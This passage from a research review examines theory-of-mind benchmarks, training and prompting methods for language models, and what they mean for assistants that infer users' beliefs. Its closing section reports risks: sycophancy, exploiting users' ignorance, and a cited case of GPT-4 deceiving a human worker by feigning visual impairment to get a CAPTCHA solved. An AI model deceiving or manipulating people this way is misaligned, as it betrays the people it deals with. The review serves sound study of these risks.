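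However, the model trained without these stories was given only cases where everyone believes the same thing. This training rewards giving the object's real location, which is wrong when the question is about a false belief. The other models may have done better because they learned to infer beliefs, or just because they did not learn to always give the real location.

Stories in which characters' beliefs differ are also rare unless someone searches for them. When the program chose simple actions at random, all the characters held the same beliefs in at least 78% of the stories. Sclar and colleagues suspect that much ordinary training text, such as news articles, has the same shortage.

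### High scores from simple rules

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on 3,200 examples, of which 2,000 resembled Hi-ToM and 1,200 came from ExploreToM. They left out ExploreToM's yes/no questions because "yes" was the right answer to about 85% of them. The training questions went up to third order, so fourth-order questions were new to the models. These are the percentages correct:

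| Model and training | Fourth-order questions | ToMi | ExploreToM, lists of actions | ExploreToM, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, untrained | 23.8 | 29.4 | 60.5 | 55.0 |
| 0.5 billion, reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 54.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 |
| 0.5 billion, supervised | 88.2 | 77.8 | 89.7 | 69.9 |
| 7 billion, untrained | 28.8 | 54.7 | 59.4 | 45.4 |
| 7 billion, reinforcement learning | 82.8 | 74.0 | 91.7 | 74.8 |
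| 7 billion, supervised | 94.0 | 80.9 | 96.0 | 78.0 |

Supervised training on answers alone often matched or beat reinforcement learning. After either kind of training, a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored above 85% on fourth-order questions, compared with 46% for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning led the smaller models to drop most of their reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM score doubled. Lu and colleagues concluded that models may be able to solve these benchmarks without working through anyone's mental states.

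Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a likely explanation. They asked a language model to propose rules that might solve a dataset without theory of mind, then tested each rule on new questions. A dataset failed if a rule beat guessing by at least 20 points, or if superficial features such as answer length made the correct answer too easy to predict. Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi all failed, while four other datasets passed.

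A model can answer 95% of Hi-ToM questions correctly, and 99% of those at the third and fourth orders, by giving the object's location when the first character named in the question leaves. For "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?", it only has to find where the cake was when Amy left. This fits a finding by You and colleagues that most fourth-order answers in Hi-ToM match the answer to a simpler question or the object's real location.

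Such a rule would explain an odd result reported by Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on different orders of Hi-ToM questions, with 900 examples each time:

| Orders used in training | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
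| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The untrained model generally did worse as the questions became more deeply nested. After training on the first three orders, it did better the deeper the nesting, and did best on fourth-order questions (what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks), which it had not been trained on. A model that had learned to reason about nested beliefs should not do better on four layers than on one. Training on fourth-order questions alone also nearly halved its score on first-order questions (what Amy thinks), even though a model that can answer fourth-order questions should be able to answer first-order ones.

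Rules learned from one dataset can also make a model worse at another. Zhong and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ExploreToM in three ways. Its ExploreToM score rose from 62% to between 94% and 96%, but its Hi-ToM score fell from 44% to about 35%. Sarangi and Salam found a similar fall, from 44% to 37%.

Both results conflict with the 29-point gain on Hi-ToM that Sclar and colleagues reported after training on ExploreToM. Sclar's team used a Llama model, which started from a lower score than Sarangi and Salam's model, and trained it on far more examples. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, but no experiment has tested them separately. Until one does, the 29-point gain is weak evidence that training on ExploreToM improves theory of mind in general.

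### Inference, test format or reasoning aloud

A model could improve after this training because it has become better at inferring beliefs, because it has learned what answers a particular test expects, or because it has learned to reason aloud before answering. Tests that differ from the training data help to separate these explanations. Sarangi and Salam trained models on every combination of three datasets and tested them on questions of other kinds. The table compares the untrained model, prompted to reason aloud, with the model trained on all three:

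| Test | Used in training? | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | Yes | 57.5 | 81.1 |
| FANToM, two-choice questions | Yes | 27.0 | 92.0 |
| Hi-ToM | Yes, except fourth order | 44.4 | 81.2 |
| OpenToM | No | 59.2 | 59.4 |
| FANToM, list questions | No | 43.0 | 41.8 |

The two FANToM results are the best evidence that the model learned a test format. Both the two-choice and list questions are about who knows what in a conversation, but the list questions require the model to name everyone who knows a fact or could answer a question. If the model had become better at tracking knowledge, it should have improved on both. The untrained model's 27% on the two-choice questions is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the 65-point gain may come from reversing a preference for the wrong answer.

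Results on mathematics tests support the same conclusion. Lu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning reduced their models' scores on school maths problems to almost zero, while reinforcement learning left the scores unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning had trained the models to answer in a word or two, so they may have stopped working through the problems.

The best evidence that training can teach some inference comes from the datasets that passed the audit. Zhong and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one of these, OpenToM, and tested it on two other datasets:

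| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 67.5 | 62.0 |
| Supervised, bare answers | 83.1 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by about 43 points on the familiar dataset, but by 9 on ExploreToM and only 3 on ToMATO, the two unfamiliar datasets. The ExploreToM gain is harder to interpret because that dataset failed the audit. Supervised training lowered the ToMATO score by almost 11 points.

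Training also improved scores on harder questions of the same kind. After training on only first-order OpenToM questions, the model scored 74% on second-order ones with reinforcement learning and 65% with supervised training, up from 46%. This is better evidence than the fourth-order gains on Hi-ToM, because the audit found no simple rule that would solve OpenToM.

Zhong and colleagues also changed a few words in each test story, such as replacing "like" with "dislike", so that the right answer changed. This partly tests whether a model uses a mental state that the story gives explicitly. In one OpenToM story, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, Grant moves them away, and the model must judge Matthew's attitude to the move.

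The changes lowered the accuracy of the model trained with supervised learning from 83.1% to 66.0%, and that of the model trained with reinforcement learning from 89.1% to 81.2%. So of the stories it first got right, the supervised model still got at least 59% right after the changes, compared with at least 79% for the reinforcement learning model. Training on bare answers apparently taught the supervised model to rely partly on something other than the words that determined the answer.

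Reasoning aloud contributed much of the gain from reinforcement learning. When the model had to answer immediately, reinforcement learning brought it to 78.7% on OpenToM, compared with 89.1% with reasoning, and its score on ToMATO was 3 points lower. On questions about attitudes, such as Matthew's, it scored 76% with reasoning but 36% without, which was no better than before training.

The habit of reasoning aloud is not enough on its own, however. In Sarangi and Salam's tests, prompting the untrained model to do so raised its OpenToM score by only 4 points. When Zhong and colleagues gave the untrained model the trained model's reasoning with the final answers removed, the untrained model's OpenToM score rose from 46.4% to 74.7%, a rise about two-thirds as large as the gain from training. Much of what the trained model had learned was therefore in the content of its reasoning.

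Lu and colleagues ran a similar test on fourth-order questions in the style of Hi-ToM. When they gave GPT-4o-mini the reasoning from their best reinforcement-trained model, with the last sentence removed, its score rose from 30.5% to 77.3%. But a shortcut in the reasoning could raise the score as easily as a correct account of what each character believes, and the reasoning could give away the answer before its last sentence.

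Supervised training on answers alone seems mainly to teach models how to answer a particular test. Reinforcement learning on datasets without an obvious shortcut seems to teach some inference, mostly by improving what the model writes before it answers. It is unclear whether this written reasoning also helps the training carry over to new datasets, because Zhong and colleagues left the model trained to answer immediately out of their comparison across datasets.

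### Training on characters' thoughts

A more direct way to teach models about minds would be to write characters' thoughts into the training text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), an AI alignment nonprofit, proposed this in its Visible Thoughts Project. It wanted writers to produce text adventures in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" describes the results. Before each description, the writer would record the dungeon master's thoughts.

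The main aim was to make models easier to understand, but many of the thoughts were about what characters knew. In MIRI's sample, the player and another student, Lior, hear a shout at a school of magic. The thoughts say that Lior knows the shout came from Morven, a fire mage, but doesn't know that Morven is attacking a zombie. Lior then says, "I hope they aren't about to set the Academy on fire." A model trained on this text would have to infer what Lior knows and then use that to predict what Lior says.

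MIRI planned to train a model separately on these two steps. The model would learn to predict the next thought from the story so far, and to predict the next part of the story from that thought and what came before. These steps match the two terms for training on a story with a stated belief, log p(m | c) and log p(b | c, m), though the thoughts also covered the plot and the player's likely interests.

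The plan called for about 100 adventures of 300,000 words each, which MIRI estimated would take 20 years of one author's time. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten adventures and $1 million for the next hundred. The project never reached the planned experiment. In its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced that it was shutting the project down because it had not produced the dataset or found someone to run such projects, and the field had moved on.

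*ToMATO* used conversations between language models, so people did not have to write them. Before each line, the speaking model wrote a private thought. The prompts started these thoughts with phrases such as "I want" or "I think that she feels" so that the dataset would cover beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. The dataset has 753 conversations and about 5,400 questions. Each question is about what a speaker was thinking at some point, and the right answer is the thought that the model wrote there.

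Hiding each speaker's thoughts, goals and personality from the other made misunderstandings more common. Human judges found a false belief about the other speaker in 51% of a sample of such exchanges, compared with 30.5% when nothing was hidden. These false beliefs concern what another person feels or wants, which stories about moved objects rarely cover.

Human participants in *ToMATO* answered 87.3% of the questions correctly. The paper's fine-tuned models scored lower, but Zhong and colleagues later used reinforcement learning on the dataset to raise a seven-billion-parameter model from 67.5% to 90.0%. These scores may come from different sets of questions, and an answer counts as correct if it matches what another language model wrote. A model could not identify the correct answer from style alone, however, because the wrong options are thoughts that the same speaker had at other points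 in the conversation.

None of this shows whether reading the thoughts helps a model. The ToMATO questions leave the thoughts out of the conversation, so a model trained on these questions has to produce a thought but never reads one in the story. Neither *ToMATO*'s main experiments nor MIRI's plan included a comparison of models trained with and without the thoughts in the text. Hwang and colleagues came closest by training models with and without descriptions of the speakers' mental states, but they did not test whether the models' guesses about the speakers were right.

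### Beliefs inside fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning could change how a model represents beliefs, or only how it turns those representations into answers. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's activations. In one of their stories, Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The model reads the story, followed by the statement that the jug contains almond milk. One probe predicts whether the statement is true, and another predicts whether Noor believes it.

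Even tiny models represented the facts well. The probe for facts reached 95% accuracy with a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and close to 100% with larger ones. Probes for characters' beliefs were less accurate, reaching about 80% with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and about 60% with a Pythia model of similar size.

Probes for characters' beliefs were up to 29 percentage points more accurate in the fine-tuned chat version of the smallest Llama 2 model than in its base model, and up to 26 points more accurate in a fine-tuned Pythia model. The gain was smaller in larger Llama models. The Pythia model was fine-tuned on general instructions, and the Llama models on instructions and human preferences. Neither kind of fine-tuning focused on stories about beliefs, so models can come to represent beliefs more clearly without special training on such stories.

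The probes also generally became more accurate when Bortoletto and colleagues added a sentence to the story saying that Noor believed the jug contained oat milk. This sentence described Noor's belief before the swap, so in versions where Noor saw the swap, the model still had to infer that the belief had changed.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Bortoletto and colleagues also changed the activations directly. They calculated a vector in much the same way as the "think" vector, but from right and wrong answers to some belief questions. They then added it to the activations while the model answered other kinds of question. In the hardest task, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model went from answering both the true belief and false belief versions correctly for 31% of the stories to doing so for 87%. The model had no further training, so it must already have had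 much of the information it needed. Some of the gains from fine-tuning on belief stories may likewise come from making better use of what a model learned in pretraining.

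## Stating mental states in the prompt

A model that wrongly predicts where Anna will look for her keys may have failed to infer what she believes, or may have inferred it but not used it. Researchers can separate these failures without training the model by stating the mental state m in the prompt, so that the answer depends only on p(b | c, m). If the model then answers correctly, it can already use stated mental states but lacks the ability to infer them. This matters for pretraining because it shows which of the two steps a model has already learned.

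### Writing out what a character does not know

In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) took ToMi stories for which an existing dataset records who perceived each event. They added a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" before every event a character missed. The models did substantially better on false belief questions and no worse on true belief ones.

Unlike "Liam thinks the radish is in the crate," the added words don't state the answer. The model still has to infer Liam's belief from his ignorance. But the words mark which event to disregard, so a model could succeed by skipping that event.

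Ordinary stories have no such marks, so Jeon and Lee's prompting method, also called PICTURE, makes the model write them. In one story, Liam, Jackson and Owen are in the front yard, where a radish is in a crate. Liam leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. The method finds where Liam will look in two steps:

1. The prompt gives the story, the question and some rules, such as that characters don't know what happens in a place after they leave it. It asks which events Liam does and does not know about, and tells the model to think step by step. GPT-3.5 goes through the events, writes that Liam does not know about the move, and concludes that he will look in the crate.
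2. A second prompt gives the model this reasoning, tells it that it is Liam, and asks the question again. It answers "the crate".

Earlier methods hide the events that a character missed. SimToM prompts the model to copy out only what Liam knows, then answer from that copy. For this story, GPT-3.5 kept Liam's arrival and departure but dropped the sentence about the crate, and then answered "the bottle". In a sample of 50 false belief questions, SimToM removed something the character knew in 30% of cases and kept something the character had missed in 18%. PICTURE made these mistakes in 6% and 2%.

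These are the percentages correct on false belief questions. PercepToM is another hiding method, in which the model first lists who perceived each event:

| Model | Method | BigToM | ToMi | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Step-by-step prompt | 90.2 | 83.3 | 76.8 |
| | SimToM | 91.5 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
| | PercepToM | 87.5 | 88.1 | 79.4 |
| | PICTURE | 96.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Step-by-step prompt | 73.3 | 72.0 | 59.9 |
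| | SimToM | 74.3 | 75.0 | 63.7 |
| | PercepToM | 63.0 | 76.8 | 57.9 |
| | PICTURE | 95.0 | 85.3 | 67.1 |

Hiding itself seems to cause some of the drop in scores. When Jeon and Lee added a hiding step to PICTURE, GPT-3.5's score on FANToM's conversations fell from 58.1% to 34.6%, while its scores on the other two benchmarks fell by less than five points. A more elaborate hiding method, Agentic-ToM, still scored higher than PICTURE on FANToM, at 64.5%.

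Compared with simply asking the question, PICTURE raised GPT-4o's accuracy on true belief questions from 64.2% to 91.1% on ToMi, but lowered it from 89.0% to 79.6% on FANToM. Asking a model what someone doesn't know may lead it to conclude that they are unaware of things they actually know.

The rules in the prompt matter too. Adding them to an ordinary step-by-step prompt raised GPT-3.5's false belief score on ToMi from 55.3% to 78.8%, but cut its true belief score from 77.5% to 48.0%. PICTURE scored 83.5% on false beliefs and 71.9% on true beliefs. So for this model, listing what Liam does and does not know helped mainly by avoiding most of the loss on true beliefs.

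### Starting the answer in someone's shoes

PICTURE helps most when something changes and somebody misses it. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) introduces Shoes-of-Others prefixing, a method intended for stories and conversations without such changes. It starts the model's answer with "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes", replacing "Sally" with the relevant character's name, and lets the model continue. The phrase makes the model likely to write about a mental state without naming one itself.

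They tested it on ToMATO's conversations and ToMBench's stories, with four-choice questions about beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. The table shows the average percentages correct for first-order questions:

| Model | Benchmark | No prefix | "Let's think step-by-step" | Shoes-of-Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ToMATO | 65.5 | 65.1 | 67.6 |
| | ToMBench | 49.3 | 48.1 | 52.1 |
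| Llama-3-8B | ToMATO | 54.9 | 64.0 | 67.5 |
| | ToMBench | 49.2 | 54.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | ToMATO | 81.4 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| | ToMBench | 66.0 | 61.3 | 68.0 |

Putting the phrase in the answer raised 28 of 30 scores, one for each combination of three models, two benchmarks and five kinds of mental state. Both exceptions were for desires on ToMBench. The gains were small except for Llama-3-8B. Putting the phrase in the prompt instead was less reliable, and lowered the average scores of both Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o mini.

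The character's name seems essential. When "others" replaced it, Llama-3-8B's score on ToMATO fell from 62.8% to 29.4%. Another wording without the name lowered the score to 16.2%, which is worse than guessing, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer.

Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the Shoes-of-Others phrase works by making the model's reasoning more faithful, meaning that it more accurately explains the model's answer. They took questions that Llama-3-8B got right with both phrases and asked GPT-4o mini which reasoning was more faithful. Where GPT-4o mini chose the Shoes-of-Others reasoning more often, the phrase also tended to raise accuracy more. Longer reasoning did not consistently go with higher accuracy.

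This is weak evidence about faithfulness, because GPT-4o mini saw only the text, and reasoning can appear to produce an answer that the model reached some other way. A more direct test would be to edit the reasoning, for example by changing what Sally wants, and check whether the answer changes to match.

### Naming a mental state without using it

In the PICTURE and Shoes-of-Others experiments, models did better once they wrote about a character's mind. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found that models can often name a mental state when asked but still fail to use it. Each of its 1,147 stories has two sentences and avoids words such as "see" and "believe". In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould,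 and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

Gu and colleagues also tried a reminder, which put the model's own answer about Mary's awareness into the prompt for the other two questions. They tried it on three models, and later added newer ones to the main test. Guessing would score 50%:

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Behaviour, with reminder | Judgement | Judgement, with reminder |
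|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 82.8 | 15.3 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 96.9 | 24.9 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | – | 40.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | – | 65.8 | – |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | – | 59.5 | – |

The reminder contains only what the model itself had produced, yet it raised the behaviour scores by about 30 points. For these questions, the models could infer Mary's ignorance when asked and use it once it was written down, but they often failed to infer it without being asked. One would expect this weakness in a model whose training text always stated beliefs between events and actions, although the experiment doesn't show that training text caused it.

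Telling a model to think step by step helped less, because the model could reason at length without considering anyone's mind. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the toolbox was dangerous and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control, even though the neighbour could not see the snake.

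On the harder judgement question, GPT-4o and Llama still scored below chance with the reminder, so they also had trouble using a mental state stated in the prompt. Rewording the question in several ways did not raise the original scores to chance either.

The near-perfect awareness scores are less impressive than they look because the main character is unaware in every story. The right answer is always "no", and there is no true-belief control. The very small model Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on awareness, higher than the reasoning model o3-mini, but only 22.1% on behaviour. It may tend to answer "no" whatever the story.

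In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) reran the test on three small open-weight models to examine whether models lack the ability to infer behaviour from a mental state, or have it but don't reliably apply it. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour, and a reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. Combining the reminder with brief training on an answered question about a similar situation raised it to 69.7%.

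This partly favours the second explanation. When the prompt included a similar question with its answer instead of a reminder, the behaviour score rose to 66.0% while the judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. A model that had started to take Mary's ignorance into account should have improved on both. The scores also depend on the testing method, since Gu and colleagues had measured 38.5% for behaviour and 54.6% for judgement with the same model.

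The gap remains in newer models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar trouble predicting what Mark would do about his missing dog.

### Models that reason without being told to

Reasoning models can supply the missing statement of mental states themselves. De Haan and colleagues tested Claude with thinking turned on and off on 14 altered versions of classic tasks. On ten of the tasks, it earned all ten available points with thinking and seven without. It scored zero on the other four in both conditions.

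In one of these tasks, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but it corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers already within their reach, but does not add a new kind of theory of mind. They also found models working through characters' perspectives unprompted, much as SimToM and PICTURE instruct them to.

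The test is small, and Claude without thinking is not the same as the base model before reasoning training. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce published benchmark scores on a paraphrased version of ToMi. o3-mini's false belief accuracy rose from 62.5% at low reasoning effort to 99.5% at high effort, but its true belief accuracy fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, so its average did not change. More reasoning apparently made this model more likely to assume that people were mistaken, not better at telling when they were. o1's true belief score, by contrast, rose with effort.

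Some models also do worse when the questions are harder or the stories are new. According to *Social-R1* (2026), o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87–88% on an easier set of questions but below 61% on ToMBench-Hard, where human experts scored 87%. Getachew and Saparov found that R1 was right every time on the classic Sally-Anne story but only 87% of the time on new random stories of the same length. In stories with 100 events, it most often failed because it ran out of space while writing down who had seen what.

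### Whether the training text still matters

If models can write out mental states for themselves, it may seem to matter less whether their training text did so. Written reasoning weakens the argument that stated beliefs deprive a model of practice at predicting behaviour from events, because a model that first writes "Liam does not know about this event" no longer has to get from the events to Liam's behaviour in one unwritten step.

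But the model must have learned to write such a sentence and to draw the right conclusion from it. Stories that state a belief after the events and before the action give practice at both steps, and so does fine-tuning on written-out thoughts. If reasoning training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, as de Haan and colleagues argue, the model must learn much of this in pretraining. PICTURE helped even the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which predates today's reasoning models. Its false belief score on ToMi rose from 32.8% to 53.0%. Written reasoning therefore probably depends on training text that states mental states, though perhaps on far less of it than a large corpus contains.

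*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a method, built on Llama-3-70B, that learns to infer beliefs without examples labelled with the right ones. On SimpleToM, it identified beliefs less accurately than the plain model (85.7% against 96.8%) but predicted actions much more accurately (93.3% against 75.6%). This suggests that a method can learn useful beliefs without such labels, although, as with MindZero, the model's pretraining data already included stated beliefs.

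The prompting studies also suggest that the first sentences to try in a rewritten corpus are those about what characters don't know, such as "Liam does not know that Owen moved the radish". This is only a guess, because a sentence that helps a model in the prompt may not teach it much in training.

Researchers could train some models on text with added statements of mental states and others on text with added physical facts, then test each model twice, once answering immediately and once reasoning in writing first. If the statements of mental states mainly teach a model what to write when it reasons, their advantage over physical facts should be larger when the model reasons first. If the advantage disappears with reasoning, the statements mainly helped with a step that the model can also do by writing it out.

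## Consequences for systems that track human intentions

People who use an AI assistant rarely say everything they want, or why they want it. Suppose Anna has a 10:00 flight and a taxi booked for 8:00. She writes to her assistant, "Move my taxi to 7:30, please." The airline has just delayed the flight until 14:00 and emailed her about it. She has not opened the email, but the assistant can read it.

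Anna requests an earlier taxi because she believes her flight leaves at 10:00. Her goal is to catch the flight without spending half the day at the airport. An assistant that simply moves the taxi would follow her request without serving that goal. Cancelling the taxi without asking could also be a mistake, since she may have another reason to go early. The best response is probably to tell her about the delay and ask what she would like to do.

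This resembles a false belief task, because something changed and Anna missed it. But test stories usually go from events to a belief to an action, while the assistant has to infer Anna's belief and goal from her action, the request. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 that Anna has heard about the delay some other way. If she would send this message 30% of the time when she doesn't know about the delay and 1% of the time when she does, the probability that she doesn't know is (0.5 × 0.3)/(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 0.97.

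Her message is implicit mental-state text, like dialogue in a play or office emails, where people ask for things and readers must infer why. Explicit text about the same morning might be a forum post that says, "I took a taxi at 7:30 because I thought my flight was at ten." The post gives the belief after the action. That order may suit an assistant, which can use both the events and the action to infer the belief.

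### Requests that leave things out

Anna's request is clear and complete, and causes trouble only because of what she doesn't know. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes two other kinds of difficult request. An ambiguous request has several possible meanings. Street's *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) gives the example "Help me file my tax return", which could mean that the user wants a tax adviser, wants the form filled in, or wants to learn how filing works. An underspecified request has one meaning but lacks information needed to carry it out. This is harder to notice because the wording doesn't show that anything is missing, and a model can fill the gap with an assumption and answer confidently.

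One way to handle ambiguity is to have the model write out what the user might mean. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses a prompt that asks for up to five interpretations with an answer to each, both when prompting the model and when training it. This wouldn't help Anna, whose request has only one interpretation.

Some tests of "intent" don't require theory of mind. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) includes requests that leave out details the user gave several messages earlier, so a model can succeed by finding the right message. For its database tasks, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) defines the user's intent by the correct query. These tests are useful, but a good score doesn't show that a model can tell when a user is mistaken.

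*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a separate model of the user helps an AI agent write software. A second agent reads the user's past sessions, keeps notes on their goals and preferences, and gives advice when the coding agent queries it. The advice becomes part of the coding agent's prompt, like a reminder of what a character in a story knows.

The team ran 500 programming tasks with vague instructions and had GPT-5 play the user. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding agent, the second agent raised the share of tasks solved from 51.9% to 63.4%. In another version of the test, where each simulated user had a history of 20 earlier sessions and particular habits, such as refusing to answer too many questions at once, the share rose from 18.1% to 59.7%. The paper's introduction gives these last two figures as 13.5% and 57.4%.

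The gain was much larger with a history, which suggests that much of the benefit came from finding preferences in old sessions. That is useful, but it is closer to record-keeping than to inferring an unstated belief. In a three-week trial, 17 professional developers fully or partly accepted 86% of the second agent's 174 suggestions. The trial had no comparison group, and some suggestions, such as keeping edits minimal, would suit almost any developer.

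### Whether story scores predict helpfulness

If training on stories about beliefs made assistants better at understanding users, developers could improve them with the datasets that already exist. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested this with four methods that raise scores on story-based tests:

- Foresee and Reflect, a prompt to imagine how a situation might develop and then reflect on it
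- Perspective-taking, based on SimToM
- Supervised fine-tuning, based on the work of Sclar and colleagues
- Reinforcement learning, based on the work of Lu and colleagues

They adapted the methods to conversation, for example by replacing the main character's name in the training stories with "I". They then tested the resulting models in simulated conversations with users. ChatBench covers maths, physics and moral questions and measures the percentage of correct final answers. The other two tests rate emotional support on qualities such as listening, empathy and safety:

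| Model | Method | ChatBench | MentalChat16K | Emotional-Support-Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 83.2 | 7.37 | 7.36 |
| | Foresee and Reflect | 83.4 | 7.58 | 7.54 |
| | Perspective-taking | 82.6 | 7.58 | 7.42 |
| | Supervised | 83.3 | 7.40 | 7.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 71.4 | 7.37 | 7.45 |
| | Foresee and Reflect | 71.0 | 7.39 | 7.50 |
| | Perspective-taking | 69.9 | 7.49 | 7.53 |
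| | Supervised | 69.6 | 7.36 | 7.39 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 70.8 | 7.38 | 7.39 |

No method reliably improved ChatBench scores, and the results for writing code and editing documents were similar. Emotional support ratings rose a little, more consistently for GPT-4o than for Llama. Both kinds of fine-tuning reliably lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct, by up to 0.40 points.

Gong and colleagues also had 100 people talk to the models about problems such as a job crisis and rank the anonymous replies. People showed no reliable preference for any method over the original model (p = 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama).

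So a gain on story-based tests is a poor guide to whether an assistant will become more helpful. The ChatBench result is weaker evidence about theory of mind itself, because a user with an elementary maths question mostly needs a model that can do maths. A fairer test would use requests like Anna's, where the assistant can succeed only by noticing what the user doesn't know. Both models are also old, and the support ratings may have left little room for improvement.

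Scores on one kind of story don't predict scores on another. In Getachew and Saparov's tests, o3-mini was the best model on three of four tasks and the worst on the fourth, which asked what one character thinks another believes. The questions about goals were the hardest, and they seem closest to what an assistant does.

### When the user "thinks" something

An assistant's notes might say, "The user thinks the deadline is Friday." The word "thinks" makes some models more likely to treat a character's belief as false, so a model that reads this note might doubt that the deadline is Friday. No study appears to have tested this with notes about users.

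Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, mostly suggests the opposite. *BASIL* (2025) found that models moved towards a belief more when the user stated it as their own than when it belonged to a third party. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a simple statement of opinion was enough to move models towards the user's view, and claiming expertise made almost no difference. A review of earlier work in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also reports that first-person opinions sway models more than third-person ones.

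*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) provides slight evidence for the hypothesis. In its tests, models classified true statements as true 85.7% of the time when asked directly, 91.2% when the user first asserted the statement, and 83.7% when the user first stated it with "I believe that". Accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower with "I believe that" than with a plain assertion. But the plain assertion may have pushed models to agree, and accuracy with "I believe that" was only 2 points lower than with the direct question.

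The evidence may be mixed because users and narrators use "think" differently. When an all-knowing narrator says that a character "thinks" something, this hints that the character is mistaken, whereas a user who writes "I think the deadline is Friday" is usually just unsure. If models are sensitive to this difference, they should be more likely to treat a belief as false when it is reported in notes by someone who seems to know the truth than when users state it themselves.

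Researchers could test this by giving a model versions of the same note that use "thinks", "says" or "knows", and asking when the deadline is. The prompts in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) are a good starting point because they attribute the same answer to the user, a friend or an expert. However, the attributed answers are always wrong, so a model that distrusted everything users think would appear independent. To avoid this, half of the notes would need to give the correct deadline.

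Suzgun and colleagues also found that models often failed to acknowledge that a user held a false belief, even when the user had just stated it, which matters more directly for assistants. They were right 54.4% of the time about first-person beliefs and 80.7% about third-person ones. If Anna wrote, "I believe my flight leaves at ten. Do I believe that?", such a model might answer no because the flight leaves at 14:00, even though she asked about her belief. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT* describes the published version of the study, which covered 24 models. The newest were over 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones but still had difficulty with sentences that began "I believe that".

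### Whether assistants should model people well

The main argument for better models of people is that an assistant needs to know what someone believes to help them get what they want, as in the example of Anna's taxi. Street adds that an assistant could leave out what a user already knows, or explain something more simply to a user who seems lost. Mistakes also become more serious when assistants can act without supervision. For example, an assistant might read a complaint about a boss as a wish to resign and send the resignation email.

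However, Street points out that accurate inferences can also be harmful. A model that can predict how its reply will make someone feel can choose a reply that pleases them over one that would be better for them in the long run. It could also exploit what a person doesn't know. Street cites a case in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by pretending to have a visual impairment. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) also lists invasion of privacy as a risk.

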